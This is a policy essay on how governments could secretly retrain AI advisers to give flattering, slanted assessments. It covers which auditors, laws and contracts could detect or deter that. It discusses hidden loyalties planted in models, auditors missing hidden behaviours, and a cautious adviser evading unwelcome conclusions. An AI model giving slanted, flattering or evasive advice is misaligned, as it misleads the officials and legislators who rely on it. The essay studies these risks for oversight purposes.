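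James II lost his throne by uniting the blocs against him. According to North and Weingast, he first used new borough charters to shut out the opposition Whigs, who won only one of the 104 seats in the rechartered boroughs. Then he turned on his own supporters, and they joined the Whigs to remove him. A government that misleads only its opponents is much safer. In *Elite Collective Agency and the State*, Ertürk (2019) adds that elites have to deter the state from abusing its power while relying on it to discipline defectors among themselves. Legislators who owe their seats to the party leadership would be in roughly the same position.

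A written standard doesn't settle these disputes by itself, since both sides can appeal to it, as they did over the CIA's 19 reports. Hadfield and Weingast (2014) argue in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* that people who enforce rules together need a shared way to decide what is punishable. For AI advisers, "the agency must keep the old model and file its reasons within 30 days" would work much better for this than "the adviser must be candid", because two parties that disagree about sanctions can still agree that the agency missed a deadline. Such a rule would only be a start, since it wouldn't catch an agency that slanted the model but kept the old one and filed its reasons on time.

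### The engineers' calculation

The director can't retrain the adviser without help. Dragu and Polborn, in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (2013), ask when a ruler's dependence on officials makes legal limits hold. In their model the ruler chooses a policy, and then the officials each choose how much effort to put into carrying it out. If the policy is illegal, an official's own effort e brings

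P(e) − T(ē) × K(e)

where P is the immediate payoff from effort, K is the penalty if the official later has to answer for it, T is the chance of that happening, and ē is the average effort of all the officials. (The full model also counts the policy's results, but no single official can affect those much.) T falls as ē rises, because a ruler whose officials work hard is more likely to keep power.

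Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official gains 4 by cooperating fully but risks a penalty of 10, while stalling brings no gain and no risk. If everybody else cooperates, the chance of the penalty is 30%, so cooperating is worth 4 − 3 = 1. If everybody else stalls, the chance is 60%, so cooperating is worth 4 − 6 = −2. Each official therefore does best by doing what the others do. A law that everyone knows about can tip officials towards stalling, because each of them can then see that the others are likely to stall too. A ruler who expects half-hearted work on an illegal policy may then settle for a legal one.

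*Consolidated Democracy, Constitutional Stability, and the Rule of Law* (Naqvi, Neumärker and Pech, 2018) reaches a similar result from the expectation that a law-abiding government won't enforce its predecessor's unlawful acts. If the director unlawfully promised an engineer a reward, the engineer would have reason to doubt that the next government would pay it.

The mechanism is probably weaker for retraining than for the abuses Dragu and Polborn had in mind, such as torture and the violent repression of protest. Those abuses require many people and have visible victims, whereas a few engineers can retrain a model. The engineers' effort hardly affects whether the government survives, and their risk depends mainly on whether the records survive. If AI agents did the retraining, the government might have no reluctant official to persuade. *Law-Following AI* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues,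 2025) raises this danger about obedient AI.

Officials can fear a later reckoning even without elections. Dragu and Polborn note that autocrats also lose power through coups, revolutions and death, and that courts in Chile and Argentina were convicting officials more than 20 years after military rule ended. But an engineer in a secure one-party state would reasonably put T close to zero.

### When a ruler would want candor anyway

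A government that corrupts its own adviser also deprives itself of good advice. The economist Ronald Wintrobe described the "dictator's dilemma" in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). The more power a ruler has to punish people, the less they dare to tell him, so he can't know how much support he really has. An AI adviser could in principle tell him what his ministers won't, unless he retrains it to agree.

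Rulers sometimes give up good advice on purpose. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), model a ruler choosing a deputy who might join a plot. A competent deputy is better at judging whether a plot would succeed, and so knows when he would gain from betraying the ruler. The ruler can promise to reward loyalty, but can keep that promise only if he survives. Weak rulers therefore tend to prefer mediocre deputies.

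This trade-off can remain with an AI adviser. The adviser has no throne to gain, but a candid draft can do some of the damage of a disloyal deputy if it reaches a rival or a parliamentary committee. The ruler has most to fear from such drafts when he is vulnerable, which is also when North and Weingast expect him to discount the future. Suppose, with invented numbers, that candid advice is worth 1 a year to him and retraining the adviser to write agreeable drafts is worth 5 immediately. If he values each year at 90% of the year before, candid advice from next year onwards is worth 9 today, so he does not retrain the adviser. At 80%, that advice is worth only 4, so he retrains the adviser.

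A ruler's self-interest best protects candid advice when errors would hurt him quickly and he can still change course. A general who needs to know whether a bridge will hold tanks, for example, has little use for an answer meant to please him. Self-interest protects candor poorly when a ruler has staked his reputation on a policy whose costs will arrive after he leaves office, as is often true of sanctions.

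The person who orders the retraining may not be the one who needs the advice. In the sanctions case, the director gains from good news while ministers are harmed by believing it, so a head of government has a selfish reason to help enforce the rule. But the dictator's dilemma gives a ruler no reason to be honest with parliament. If he wants candor only for himself, he can keep the original model in his office and give everyone else the retrained one.

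### How likely does exposure have to be?

Where self-interest fails, a penalty has to make up the difference. A simple condition, in the spirit of Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), is that tampering pays when

b > p × s × L

where b is the benefit to the person who orders it, after subtracting the cost of worse advice, p is the chance of exposure, s is the chance of a sanction once the tampering is exposed, and L is the loss the sanction imposes on that person. Classification reduces p. Control over the enforcers reduces s. Because the terms multiply, a severe penalty achieves nothing if either chance is zero.

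Suppose that an auditor, a legislative committee, an engineer and an allied government could each expose the retraining, and that each would do so 30% of the time, independently of the others. All the numbers in this example are invented. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%.

Who controls the channels matters much more than how many there are. Suppose one secrecy order silences all four channels in 80% of cases. They can act only in the remaining 20%, so the chance falls to 0.20 × 76% ≈ 15%. Doubling the number of channels to eight raises it only to 19% if the same order covers them all. Moving one of the original four beyond the order's reach raises it to 39%, because that channel can still act when the others are silenced.

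If the government gains 5 by tampering, loses 40 if sanctioned, and has a 50% chance of being sanctioned once exposed, the expected penalty with four free channels is 0.76 × 0.5 × 40 ≈ 15, which is enough to deter tampering. The secrecy order cuts the expected penalty to about 3, which is too little to deter it. Keeping one channel outside the order raises the penalty to about 8, which is enough again. But if the government appoints friendly enforcers and the chance of a sanction drops to 10%, the expected penalty falls to about 3 even with all four channels free. Protecting the channels therefore isn't enough if enforcers are unlikely to act on what is exposed.

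A legislature might try to compensate with a harsher penalty. With both the secrecy order and the friendly enforcers in place, the penalty would have to exceed about 330 to deter tampering. But outsiders can mistake an honest repair for corruption. If a director who repairs a real bias faces even a 2% chance of a wrongful sanction, a penalty of 330 means an expected loss of 6.6. That could easily be more than the repair is worth to the director, so very harsh penalties could also deter directors from fixing real faults in the advisers.

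### Norms and professional loyalty

All these models explain obedience to rules mainly by what people stand to gain or lose. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected to this kind of explanation in *The Concept of Law* (1961). The nineteenth-century theorist John Austin had treated law as commands backed by threats, but Hart argued that officials also use rules as standards for judging their own and each other's conduct. On that view, a judge may rule against the government simply because she thinks the law requires it.

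John Brehm and Scott Gates found evidence of something like this among American public employees, including police officers and social workers. In *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage* (1997), they report that employees' own preferences and those of their colleagues influenced their work more than supervisors' rewards and punishments did. An engineer who considers it shameful to falsify an assessment may refuse to do it even if no one would punish her for it.

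The models can account for part of this objection. They can treat shame as lowering the payoff from cooperating, and Hurwicz's intervenors are people whose ethics rule out corruption. But then much of the explanation depends on norms, and the models don't explain where those norms come from. Hadfield and Weingast object from the other side that theories that simply assume people prefer to obey the law leave too much unexplained. The coordination models are also better at identifying what would make resistance easier than at predicting whether it will happen, because the same payoffs can support either resistance or silence.

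Professional loyalty does offer protection, but how much depends on who does the work. A government that can choose the engineers for a classified programme can choose ones who lack that loyalty, and it needs far fewer engineers than it would need analysts to slant the same reports by hand. Even a loyal professional may only be able to preserve the evidence, as Curlee did in Baghdad.

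## How well have protections for candid human analysts held?

Intelligence analysts are the closest human equivalent of the AI adviser in the sanctions case, and American law has protected their candor since 2004. The protections have been fairly good at establishing afterwards that something went wrong, but much worse at preventing it, and they have not kept people in their jobs.

Protections for candid analysts followed an intelligence failure over Iraq. In 2002 American agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but searchers found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion. *Analysis*, a chapter by the presidential commission that examined the failure, describes analysts' job as telling policymakers "what they know, what they don't know, what they think, and why".

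### The rules written after Iraq

The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 created two roles to protect candid analysis, described in the U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*. One official reviews finished analysis and may not take part in producing it. The other, an ombudsman, hears analysts' complaints about politicisation, meaning analysis bent to suit a policy or a party. A 2020 law gave the CIA its own ombudsman.

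| Protector | Who chooses the protector | What the protector can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer of finished analysis | Director of National Intelligence | Review reports on selected topics and recommend improvements |
| ODNI ombuds | Director of National Intelligence | Counsel analysts, arbitrate, recommend changes, open inquiries |
| CIA ombudsman | CIA director | Investigate complaints, decide whether politicisation occurred, recommend a remedy, report to Congress |

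These laws don't let any of the three order an agency to correct a report, reinstate an analyst or hand over documents. All three depend on Congress to act on what they find. In 2019, Congress replaced annual written reports on the first protector's reviews with briefings. A 2022 law requires an annual written report on complaints to the ombuds, but the report covers only their number and themes, and the requirement expires in December 2027.

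The analytic standards are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which a Director of National Intelligence signed, so a later director could rewrite them without asking Congress. Under the ODNI directive, most analysts first go through their own agency's complaints procedure, but they can go straight to the ombuds if they believe that procedure won't keep their complaint confidential. Reviewers also have to judge whether a report was objective, and *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* points out that the directive assumes they can apply its standards consistently.

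One of the CIA ombudsman's duties suits AI advisers unusually well. The ombudsman must monitor subjects with a high risk of politicisation and check that any change in the agency's conclusions came from proper analysis. The sudden swing from failure to progress in the sanctions case is the kind of change an ombudsman should examine, but the director who ordered it would also have appointed the ombudsman.

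### Central Command and the campaign in Iraq

In June 2014 the jihadist group Islamic State captured Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities. US Central Command ran the American campaign against the group and also produced intelligence on how the campaign was going. On 28 May 2015 an analyst there who was employed by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) complained to the DIA's inspector general. The analyst alleged that the command's intelligence chiefs were using many small edits to impose a false story that Iraqi forces were doing well and Islamic State was struggling. A second analyst made similar allegations.

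Three Republican members of Congress investigated the complaint as the House Joint Task Force (2016). They found that the command's reports were consistently more optimistic than its own senior analysts were, and typically more optimistic than events warranted. In a survey, 40% of the command's analysts said they had experienced an attempt to distort or suppress intelligence in the past year. The Pentagon gave the task force only part of what it asked for and insisted on having officials in the room during interviews, and four analysts declined to be interviewed.

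Glenn Fine, the Pentagon's acting inspector general, had far more evidence. His testimony, *Department of Defense Office of Inspector General Report of Investigation on Allegations* (Fine, 2017), describes a team of more than 30 people who interviewed 120 witnesses. They also compared the first and final versions of 140 randomly sampled reports, edit by edit. They found no statistically significant slant in the edits over the whole period, although from October 2014 to January 2015 more of them made Islamic State look weaker. Fine did not substantiate the allegation of falsified intelligence and found no systematic or intentional distortion. Yet almost half of the analysts who gave his team an opinion believed that somebody was skewing the intelligence.

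These findings conflict less than they seem to. The task force mainly asked whether the reports were too optimistic, while Fine also had to decide whether the leaders meant to distort them, which is much harder to prove. Fine's evidence on intent is stronger than the task force's. He also found that some officials in other agencies thought the command's reports matched their own, while others found them somewhat more optimistic.

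Fine made 29 recommendations, mostly about communication and procedure, and left senior leaders to review the performance of the officials involved. The complaint had some effect before he finished. Witnesses told the task force that conditions slowly began to improve once his office started investigating, and the command reversed many of its changes to how it reviewed reports. Still, about 20 months passed between the first complaint and the inspector general's report.

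Fine's comparison of drafts wouldn't work on the sanctions adviser, because its first draft would already be slanted and nobody would need to edit it. An investigator would need the model from before the retraining to write drafts for comparison.

### The 2020 election reports

The ombuds faced a harder test in 2020, when analysts complained that officials were distorting intelligence on Russian and Chinese interference in that year's presidential election. Barry Zulauf, who held the post, had already begun a review when leaders of the Senate intelligence committee asked him for one, five days before the vote. In his report, which ODNI (2021) sent to the committee on 6 January, he concluded that there had been attempts to politicise the intelligence.

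The worst example was a set of talking points from March 2020 that differed substantively from what the agencies had agreed. Zulauf could not find anyone who admitted to writing them. Richard Grenell, then the acting Director of National Intelligence, delayed a later memo for weeks, and Zulauf called the editing of that memo apparently politically motivated. Some analysts who worked on China also seemed reluctant to bring their findings forward because they disagreed with the policies those findings might support.

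The case shows that an appointee can criticise the people above him. John Ratcliffe, Grenell's successor, appointed Zulauf and thought the analysts were wrong about China, but he accepted Zulauf's recommendations. However, the report came two months after the election, and Zulauf did not interview Grenell, who was outside his authority after leaving the office.

Zulauf also had reviewers do the usual grading of the finished reports against the analytic standards, and they found no evidence of politicisation. The evidence came from emails and interviews about how officials had edited and delayed the reports. A retrained AI adviser's answers could pass a similar review, so an auditor would also want the correspondence of whoever ordered the retraining.

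### Removing the people responsible

A government can also remove the people responsible for a report instead of arguing over it. The Trump administration did this, or appeared to, three times in 2025.

The first removals were at the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of all the intelligence agencies. In April the council judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the operations of the gang Tren de Aragua in the United States. President Trump had claimed the opposite when he invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law, to deport alleged members. In May, Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, dismissed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said they had politicised intelligence. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, replied that without evidence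 for that charge, analysts could only conclude that their jobs depended on agreeing with the president. Emails published by The New York Times support his reading. They show that Gabbard's acting chief of staff asked for the assessment to be rewritten so that nobody could use it against Gabbard or the president.

The second case is less clear. In June, American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and Trump said the sites had been obliterated. In a leaked preliminary assessment, the DIA estimated that the strikes had set Iran's programme back by only a few months. The White House called the assessment wrong, and Ratcliffe, by then director of the CIA, said the damage would take years to repair. On 22 August Defense Secretary Hegseth removed the DIA's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, and officials cited only a loss of confidence. Senator Warner said the administration was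 treating intelligence as a loyalty test. But Hegseth removed two admirals on the same day, so the assessment may not have been his only reason.

The third case involved official statistics. On 1 August the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Trump dismissed its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and said the figures were rigged to make him look bad. His economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, pointed to the size of the revisions. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same job in his first term, called the dismissal groundless. The commissioner doesn't compile the figures, and the bureau routinely revises them as late survey answers arrive. McEntarfer's four-year term and Senate confirmation didn't protect her from dismissal.

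The bureau's next report was even less welcome, showing only 22,000 new jobs in August and revising June's small gain to a loss. The staff and their published methods were still in place after the commissioner had gone, and investors, who watch the figures closely, would probably have noticed a sudden change. These protections won't hold everywhere. In 2007 Argentina's government replaced the official in charge of its consumer price index, and for years afterwards official inflation ran far below private estimates. Intelligence agencies in every country lack the bureau's outside checks, because almost nobody can compare a secret assessment with an independent one.

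### What section 603 would change

A bill before Congress would make the analytic standards harder to rewrite. Section 603 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (S. 4615, 2026) would put most of Directive 203 into law. Agency heads could add to the standards but not contradict them. Any report of 300 words or more that draws on several types of intelligence would need a section explaining its sources, its uncertainties, the alternatives considered and any change from earlier judgments. The President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary prepared for the president, would not need one.

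In the sanctions case, the first report of progress would therefore have to state openly that it reversed earlier judgments. The directive already calls for this, but it mostly uses "should" where the bill uses "shall". Most of the standards apply to the report, so they would cover one drafted by an AI adviser. But the objectivity standard applies to "an analyst", and it is unclear who that would be if no human helped write the report. Section 603 has no rule about retraining an adviser or changing its instructions.

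The section is also weak on enforcement, since it sets no penalty and does not mention the ombuds. Agency heads would design the measures of their own agencies' compliance, use them to evaluate individual analysts and inform Congress. The section also leaves out the directive's instruction not to avoid difficult judgments for fear of being wrong, which might make it easier for a cautious adviser to comply without ever reaching an unwelcome conclusion.

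The Senate Intelligence Committee approved the bill by 14 votes to 3 on 20 May 2026, according to its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Senator Ron Wyden, who voted against it, objected that it would end Senate confirmation for the chief lawyers of the CIA and ODNI. Those lawyers would presumably advise their agencies on what section 603 requires. The House intelligence committee had approved its own bill by late July, according to Vance's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (2026). Neither bill appears to have become law by early December. Congress passed the previous year's intelligence act in December 2025 as part of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), so this year's could still pass the same way.

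### What a replaced model leaves behind

In all these cases, outsiders learned what had happened largely because people were involved. Analysts at Central Command complained, answered surveys and sat for interviews. Officials in 2020 left emails. Collins, Kruse and McEntarfer left empty posts that reporters and members of Congress could ask about. Each of them could also still remember what had happened and testify to it.

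The sanctions adviser couldn't resign in protest, and retraining it would leave no vacancy for anyone to notice. If surveyed about political pressure, it would give whatever answer its training had made likely. The labor bureau was resilient because the staff who produced its figures stayed when the commissioner left. Retraining an adviser is closer to replacing the whole staff overnight with people who never saw the old figures. Human analysts who check the adviser's drafts might still notice the change, but an agency that relies on AI to write its reports is likely to have fewer of them.

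But a stored copy of the old model could give investigators better evidence than an analyst in some ways. The task force worried that the four analysts who refused interviews feared reprisals. A stored model has no career to protect, and its memory doesn't fade. If the agency had also kept the source documents, investigators could give the same ones to both versions of the adviser and compare the drafts, on thousands of reports if necessary, which they couldn't do with an analyst who had left.

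Investigators couldn't learn from the old model why the director replaced it, so they would still need the order, the emails and the engineers' testimony. They could trust the stored copy only if someone outside the agency had kept it or its hash.

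## Who audits government AI, and who can dismiss the auditors?

In the United States, several bodies could in principle keep that copy and test the adviser against it. An agency's own staff can test the models it uses. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, evaluates models that AI companies agree to share. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, helps with such evaluations through its AI Security Center, according to *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in government. Inspectors general investigate their own agencies, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigates the executive branch for Congress.

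| Body | Who chooses its head | Who can dismiss its head | What it can see | Whom it reports to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency testers | Agency leaders | Agency leaders | The agency's own models and data | Agency leaders |
| CAISI | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Models that companies share voluntarily | Commerce Department |
| NSA | President, with Senate approval | President | Classified networks, and models that companies share voluntarily | Defense Secretary and Director of National Intelligence |
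| Inspectors general of large agencies | President, with Senate approval | President, after notice to Congress | Most agency records | Agency head and Congress |
| GAO | President, with Senate approval, advised by a commission of Congress | Congress | Most agency records, with an exception for intelligence | Congress |

The bodies with the best access tend to have the least independence. Testers inside the intelligence agency could open the folder of rewritten assessments, but they work for the director who ordered the rewrites. The Comptroller General, who heads the GAO, doesn't answer to the president and can sue most agencies that withhold records. But the law bars such suits over activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence, and that exemption would probably cover the sanctions programme.

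Inspectors general come closest to having both. But the CIA's director can halt an investigation by the agency's inspector general to protect vital national security interests. The director must then give the congressional intelligence committees a reason within seven days, so the committees would at least know that an investigation had been halted.

### A classified test of hacking skills

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, to develop a classified process for testing the most capable models. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted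 partners.

The tests measure "advanced cyber capabilities", such as how well a model finds and exploits flaws in software, so a sycophantic adviser could score the same as a candid one. They would also have missed the retraining in the sanctions case, because the government sees the model before its release and the director retrained the adviser afterwards. The order does not require an agency to submit a model that it has altered itself.

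There is a good reason to keep a hacking test secret, since publishing it could show adversaries which attacks the government can detect. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, grants this in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026), but objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the GAO no role. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to Trump on 9 September, asked the administration to publish the voluntary framework. The argument for secrecy is weaker for a test of candor, because an adversary would learn very little from how often an adviser agrees with its users.

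The administration may also have stopped the civilian tester, CAISI, from publishing its assessments of models. Hickok writes that, within days of the order, the press reported that the administration had asked CAISI to do so. This account is second-hand, so it is weaker evidence than a published instruction would be. If it is right, outsiders have lost a useful source. In 2025 CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported how often they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives. It could use much the same method to look for an American government's narratives in an American model, but the Commerce Department would decide whether to run the test and whether to release the result.

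The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) includes a proposal to make the order's tests more independent, on the grounds that the NSA both helps write the benchmark and decides which models meet it. Federally funded research centers, which are nonprofit laboratories working mainly for one government sponsor, would run the tests, and the NSA's director would still make the final decision. The proposal treats the centers as disinterested because AI companies don't fund them. That reasonably addresses worries about the companies' influence, but it doesn't help with judging whether a model flatters the government, because the centers in the proposal depend on Defense Department funding.

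### Auditors hired by the companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised to bring in auditors from outside the government when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Under the accord, each company is to have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

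The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the companies agreed to form the team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their controls in place and aim to hold the board committee's first review. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

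Nothing in these accounts of the accord extends the audits to models altered for government use. The controls are meant to monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as intended, especially for hacking and for biological and chemical weapons. An auditor could read "alignment" broadly enough to include sycophancy. But if an agency retrains its own copy of a model, it does so outside the company being audited, and the agency has not signed the accord. If the company does the retraining on a classified site, the auditor needs the government's permission to inspect it. If the company retrains the adviser as the government asked, an auditor might find that every control worked as intended.

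The audits could still catch a company that slanted its ordinary model to please officials, since they would cover that model. But the public might not hear of it, because the auditor reports to the company's board. The task force that set the deadlines is also part of the government. Its chair, Jay Clayton, is the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees agencies like the one in the sanctions case.

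### Seventeen inspectors general

Until 2025, inspectors general looked like the best-protected auditors in the executive branch. Congress passed the Inspector General Act in 1978, after Watergate, and strengthened the inspectors' protection in 2022 because Trump had removed several in his first term with little explanation. Since then, a president has had to give Congress 30 days' notice before removing one, along with a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons", as quoted by the legal news site Law & Crime.

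On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress notice or reasons. They included all but two of the inspectors general in cabinet departments. The eight who later sued had each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", according to AccessWDUN (2025), a local news site.

Government Executive (2025) reported that the White House called the inspectors "rogue, partisan bureaucrats" who had turned the justice system against their political enemies. In court, the government's lawyers argued that the limits on removal interfered with the president's constitutional power to dismiss officials. A president needs some way to remove a biased inspector general, and the 2022 law already allowed that, provided the president explained the decision to Congress first.

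Judge Ana Reyes ruled on 24 September 2025 that Trump had broken the law, which she called "obvious", but she refused to reinstate the eight inspectors general. They had to show irreparable harm, and she found that losing 30 days in office did not qualify, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). Earlier in the case, she had worried that reinstatement would achieve little, because the president could put the inspectors on leave at once and then remove them again with proper notice, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

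So even if a president obeys the law, it mainly guarantees a warning. A warning has some value, because an inspector about to expose the sanctions programme would have a month to brief Congress, and the president would have to put a reason in writing. But Fine's investigation of Central Command took about 20 months from the first complaint to the report. A president who removed the inspector early in an investigation like that could choose who finished it. The 2022 law limits temporary replacements mostly to people already working in inspectors general's offices, but for the permanent post the president can nominate anyone the Senate will accept.

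Future presidents can also learn from Reyes's ruling roughly what consequences to expect from a breach. The eight inspectors sought reinstatement and back pay, but the Treasury would cover any back pay they win. So in the earlier condition for when tampering is worthwhile, the loss to the person who ordered the dismissals is close to zero.

### Which officials the president may dismiss

Congress might try to protect an AI auditor more firmly by forbidding the president to dismiss its head without good cause. A 1935 Supreme Court decision, *Humphrey's Executor*, allowed Congress to do this for the members of some commissions, but in June 2026 the Court overruled what remained of that decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three.

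Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, because her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law allowed him to remove her only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The majority held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who answers to voters for how it is used and so must be able to dismiss the people who use it. An agency uses executive power when it carries out a law against private parties, for example by issuing binding regulations or suing companies.

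If an AI regulator licensed models, the president could therefore almost certainly dismiss its leaders at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the same is probably now true of the members of dozens of existing commissions. The governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, are an exception. On the same day, the court upheld their protection from removal because of the bank's distinct history, which no new AI auditor would share.

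The decision left open how much protection lower-ranking officials can have, including those who might test an agency's models. The government can dismiss most career employees only for reasons that "promote the efficiency of the service", after notice and a chance to respond. The Justice Department ignored those rules when it dismissed the prosecutor Maurene Comey in July 2025, citing the president's constitutional powers, according to *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* (Furman, 2026). Furman, the judge in the case, found such dismissals unlawful in October 2026, according to *Judge* (Wagner, 2026). *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reported that a federal appeals court also considered in November what *Slaughter* means for two small government boards.

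Furman's ruling would do little to protect a tester in the sanctions case. The CIA's director can dismiss any agency employee when he considers it advisable in the interests of the United States, regardless of other employment laws.

However, *Slaughter* leaves room for a different kind of auditor. The majority wrote that Congress may establish independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", as long as they exercise no executive power. A body that tests AI advisers and reports to Congress would seem to qualify, though probably not if it could also order an agency to restore its old model. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the Comptroller General dictate spending cuts to the president. It reasoned that Congress can remove the Comptroller General, and so can't give that official power to execute the law.

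Congress therefore has to choose between an evaluator that the president can't dismiss but that can only inspect and report, and one that can issue orders but works for the president.

### An evaluator that answers to Congress

The Foundation for American Innovation wants an evaluator that can only inspect models and report what it finds. It argues that if a model secretly favoured its maker or a foreign state, the executive branch would want to know and could use CAISI, the NSA and the agencies' own testers to find out. But if the model favoured the executive branch, those testers would be looking for a bias their superiors might prefer to keep. The foundation adds that officials can use their access to a model to shape it as well as check it.

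The executive branch is less united than this implies. In the sanctions case the director is misleading ministers, who would benefit from an honest test. A newly elected government would also have a strong motive to look for loyalties its predecessor had left in the adviser. But ministers would first have to suspect something, and a new government's search might come years after the decisions the adviser distorted. The foundation is right that nobody can count on the executive to investigate itself while it still benefits from the retraining.

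The foundation proposes that Congress give the job of auditing government AI to the GAO or to a new body with similar protection from the president. The evaluator would have legal authority to test the models the government uses and the commercial models they come from. It would report to Congress and publish what it could. The foundation expects some AI companies to welcome this, because a company under pressure to plant a hidden loyalty could truthfully reply that auditors would find it. That expectation is too optimistic, since auditors have often missed hidden behaviours in experiments, but even a moderate risk of discovery would give a reluctant company an excuse to refuse.

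**Clearance and access.** Some GAO staff hold security clearances, but an agency also has to accept that they need to know about a particular programme. A new law could settle that by entitling the evaluator to every model an agency uses for analysis, along with its earlier versions and training data. It would also have to remove the exception that stops the GAO from suing over foreign intelligence records. Without those changes, the evaluator could test the commercial version of the sanctions adviser without ever seeing the version that advises ministers. The foundation suggests that independent researchers begin testing commercial models now. That would be a good check on the companies and on congressional offices' own AI tools, but it would also miss the version that advises ministers.

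The evaluator would need people who can investigate models, and AI companies pay such people far more than Congress does. As a rough guide to the cost, the Federation of American Scientists suggests planning for $30–75 million in the first year of its proposed testing programme and $20–50 million a year after that. Those figures are for research centers that already have secure buildings and technical staff, so the GAO might have to spend more. The money is small by the standards of federal AI spending, but the evaluator would need it every year. A government can also weaken a tester by shrinking its staff, without dismissing its head. CISA, one of the agencies responsible for the new hacking tests, has lost a third of its staff under the Trump administration, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

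Moving the evaluator to Congress would protect it from budget cuts by the president but expose it to cuts by Congress. In 2025 a House committee proposed cutting the GAO's funding by about half, but the final law kept it roughly level.

The majority in *Slaughter* warned that an agency insulated from the president often becomes more subservient to Congress. That is the purpose of this proposal, but it is a weakness when the president's party controls both houses. That party might then appoint a friendly evaluator, or never request tests of anything the president cares about.

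The Comptroller General, who heads the GAO, serves a single 15-year term, longer than any president can serve. Apart from impeachment, removal requires a joint resolution of Congress for specified causes, which the president normally has to sign. A president and a bare majority in Congress could therefore remove the Comptroller General together, but neither could do it alone. The president still nominates the Comptroller General, though, and Trump got the chance to name a successor when the last full term ended in December 2025.

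Letting the opposition start a test would probably be the most useful safeguard. The GAO already gives requests from the senior minority member of a committee the same priority as requests from its chair. A law could turn that practice into a right, so that the majority couldn't stop the minority from requesting a test of the sanctions adviser. Both parties would have some reason to support the law, since each expects to be in opposition at some point.

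Britain also gives the opposition a part in choosing the auditor. The prime minister proposes the head of the National Audit Office to the House of Commons, but needs the agreement of the chair of the public accounts committee, who is by convention an opposition MP. The appointment lasts ten years, and removal requires a vote of both houses of Parliament. By contrast, the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models in Britain, is part of a government department, much like CAISI.

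Most countries have a national audit office, so most could in principle adopt the foundation's proposal. It would work best where the office already answers to a parliament that the government does not always control. China's National Audit Office is part of the government it audits, so giving it the power to test AI advisers would only add another tester that the government controls.

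## Can AI companies protect candor through their contracts?

AI companies don't answer to the government the way its own auditors do, and they have something it wants. A company could therefore sell an agency an adviser on condition that nobody retrains it in secret. The best evidence on whether such a condition would hold is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026. It concerned surveillance and autonomous weapons, not candor, but Anthropic was trying to hold the government to contract terms it had come to resent, and a company with a candor clause would have to do the same.

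### The Anthropic dispute

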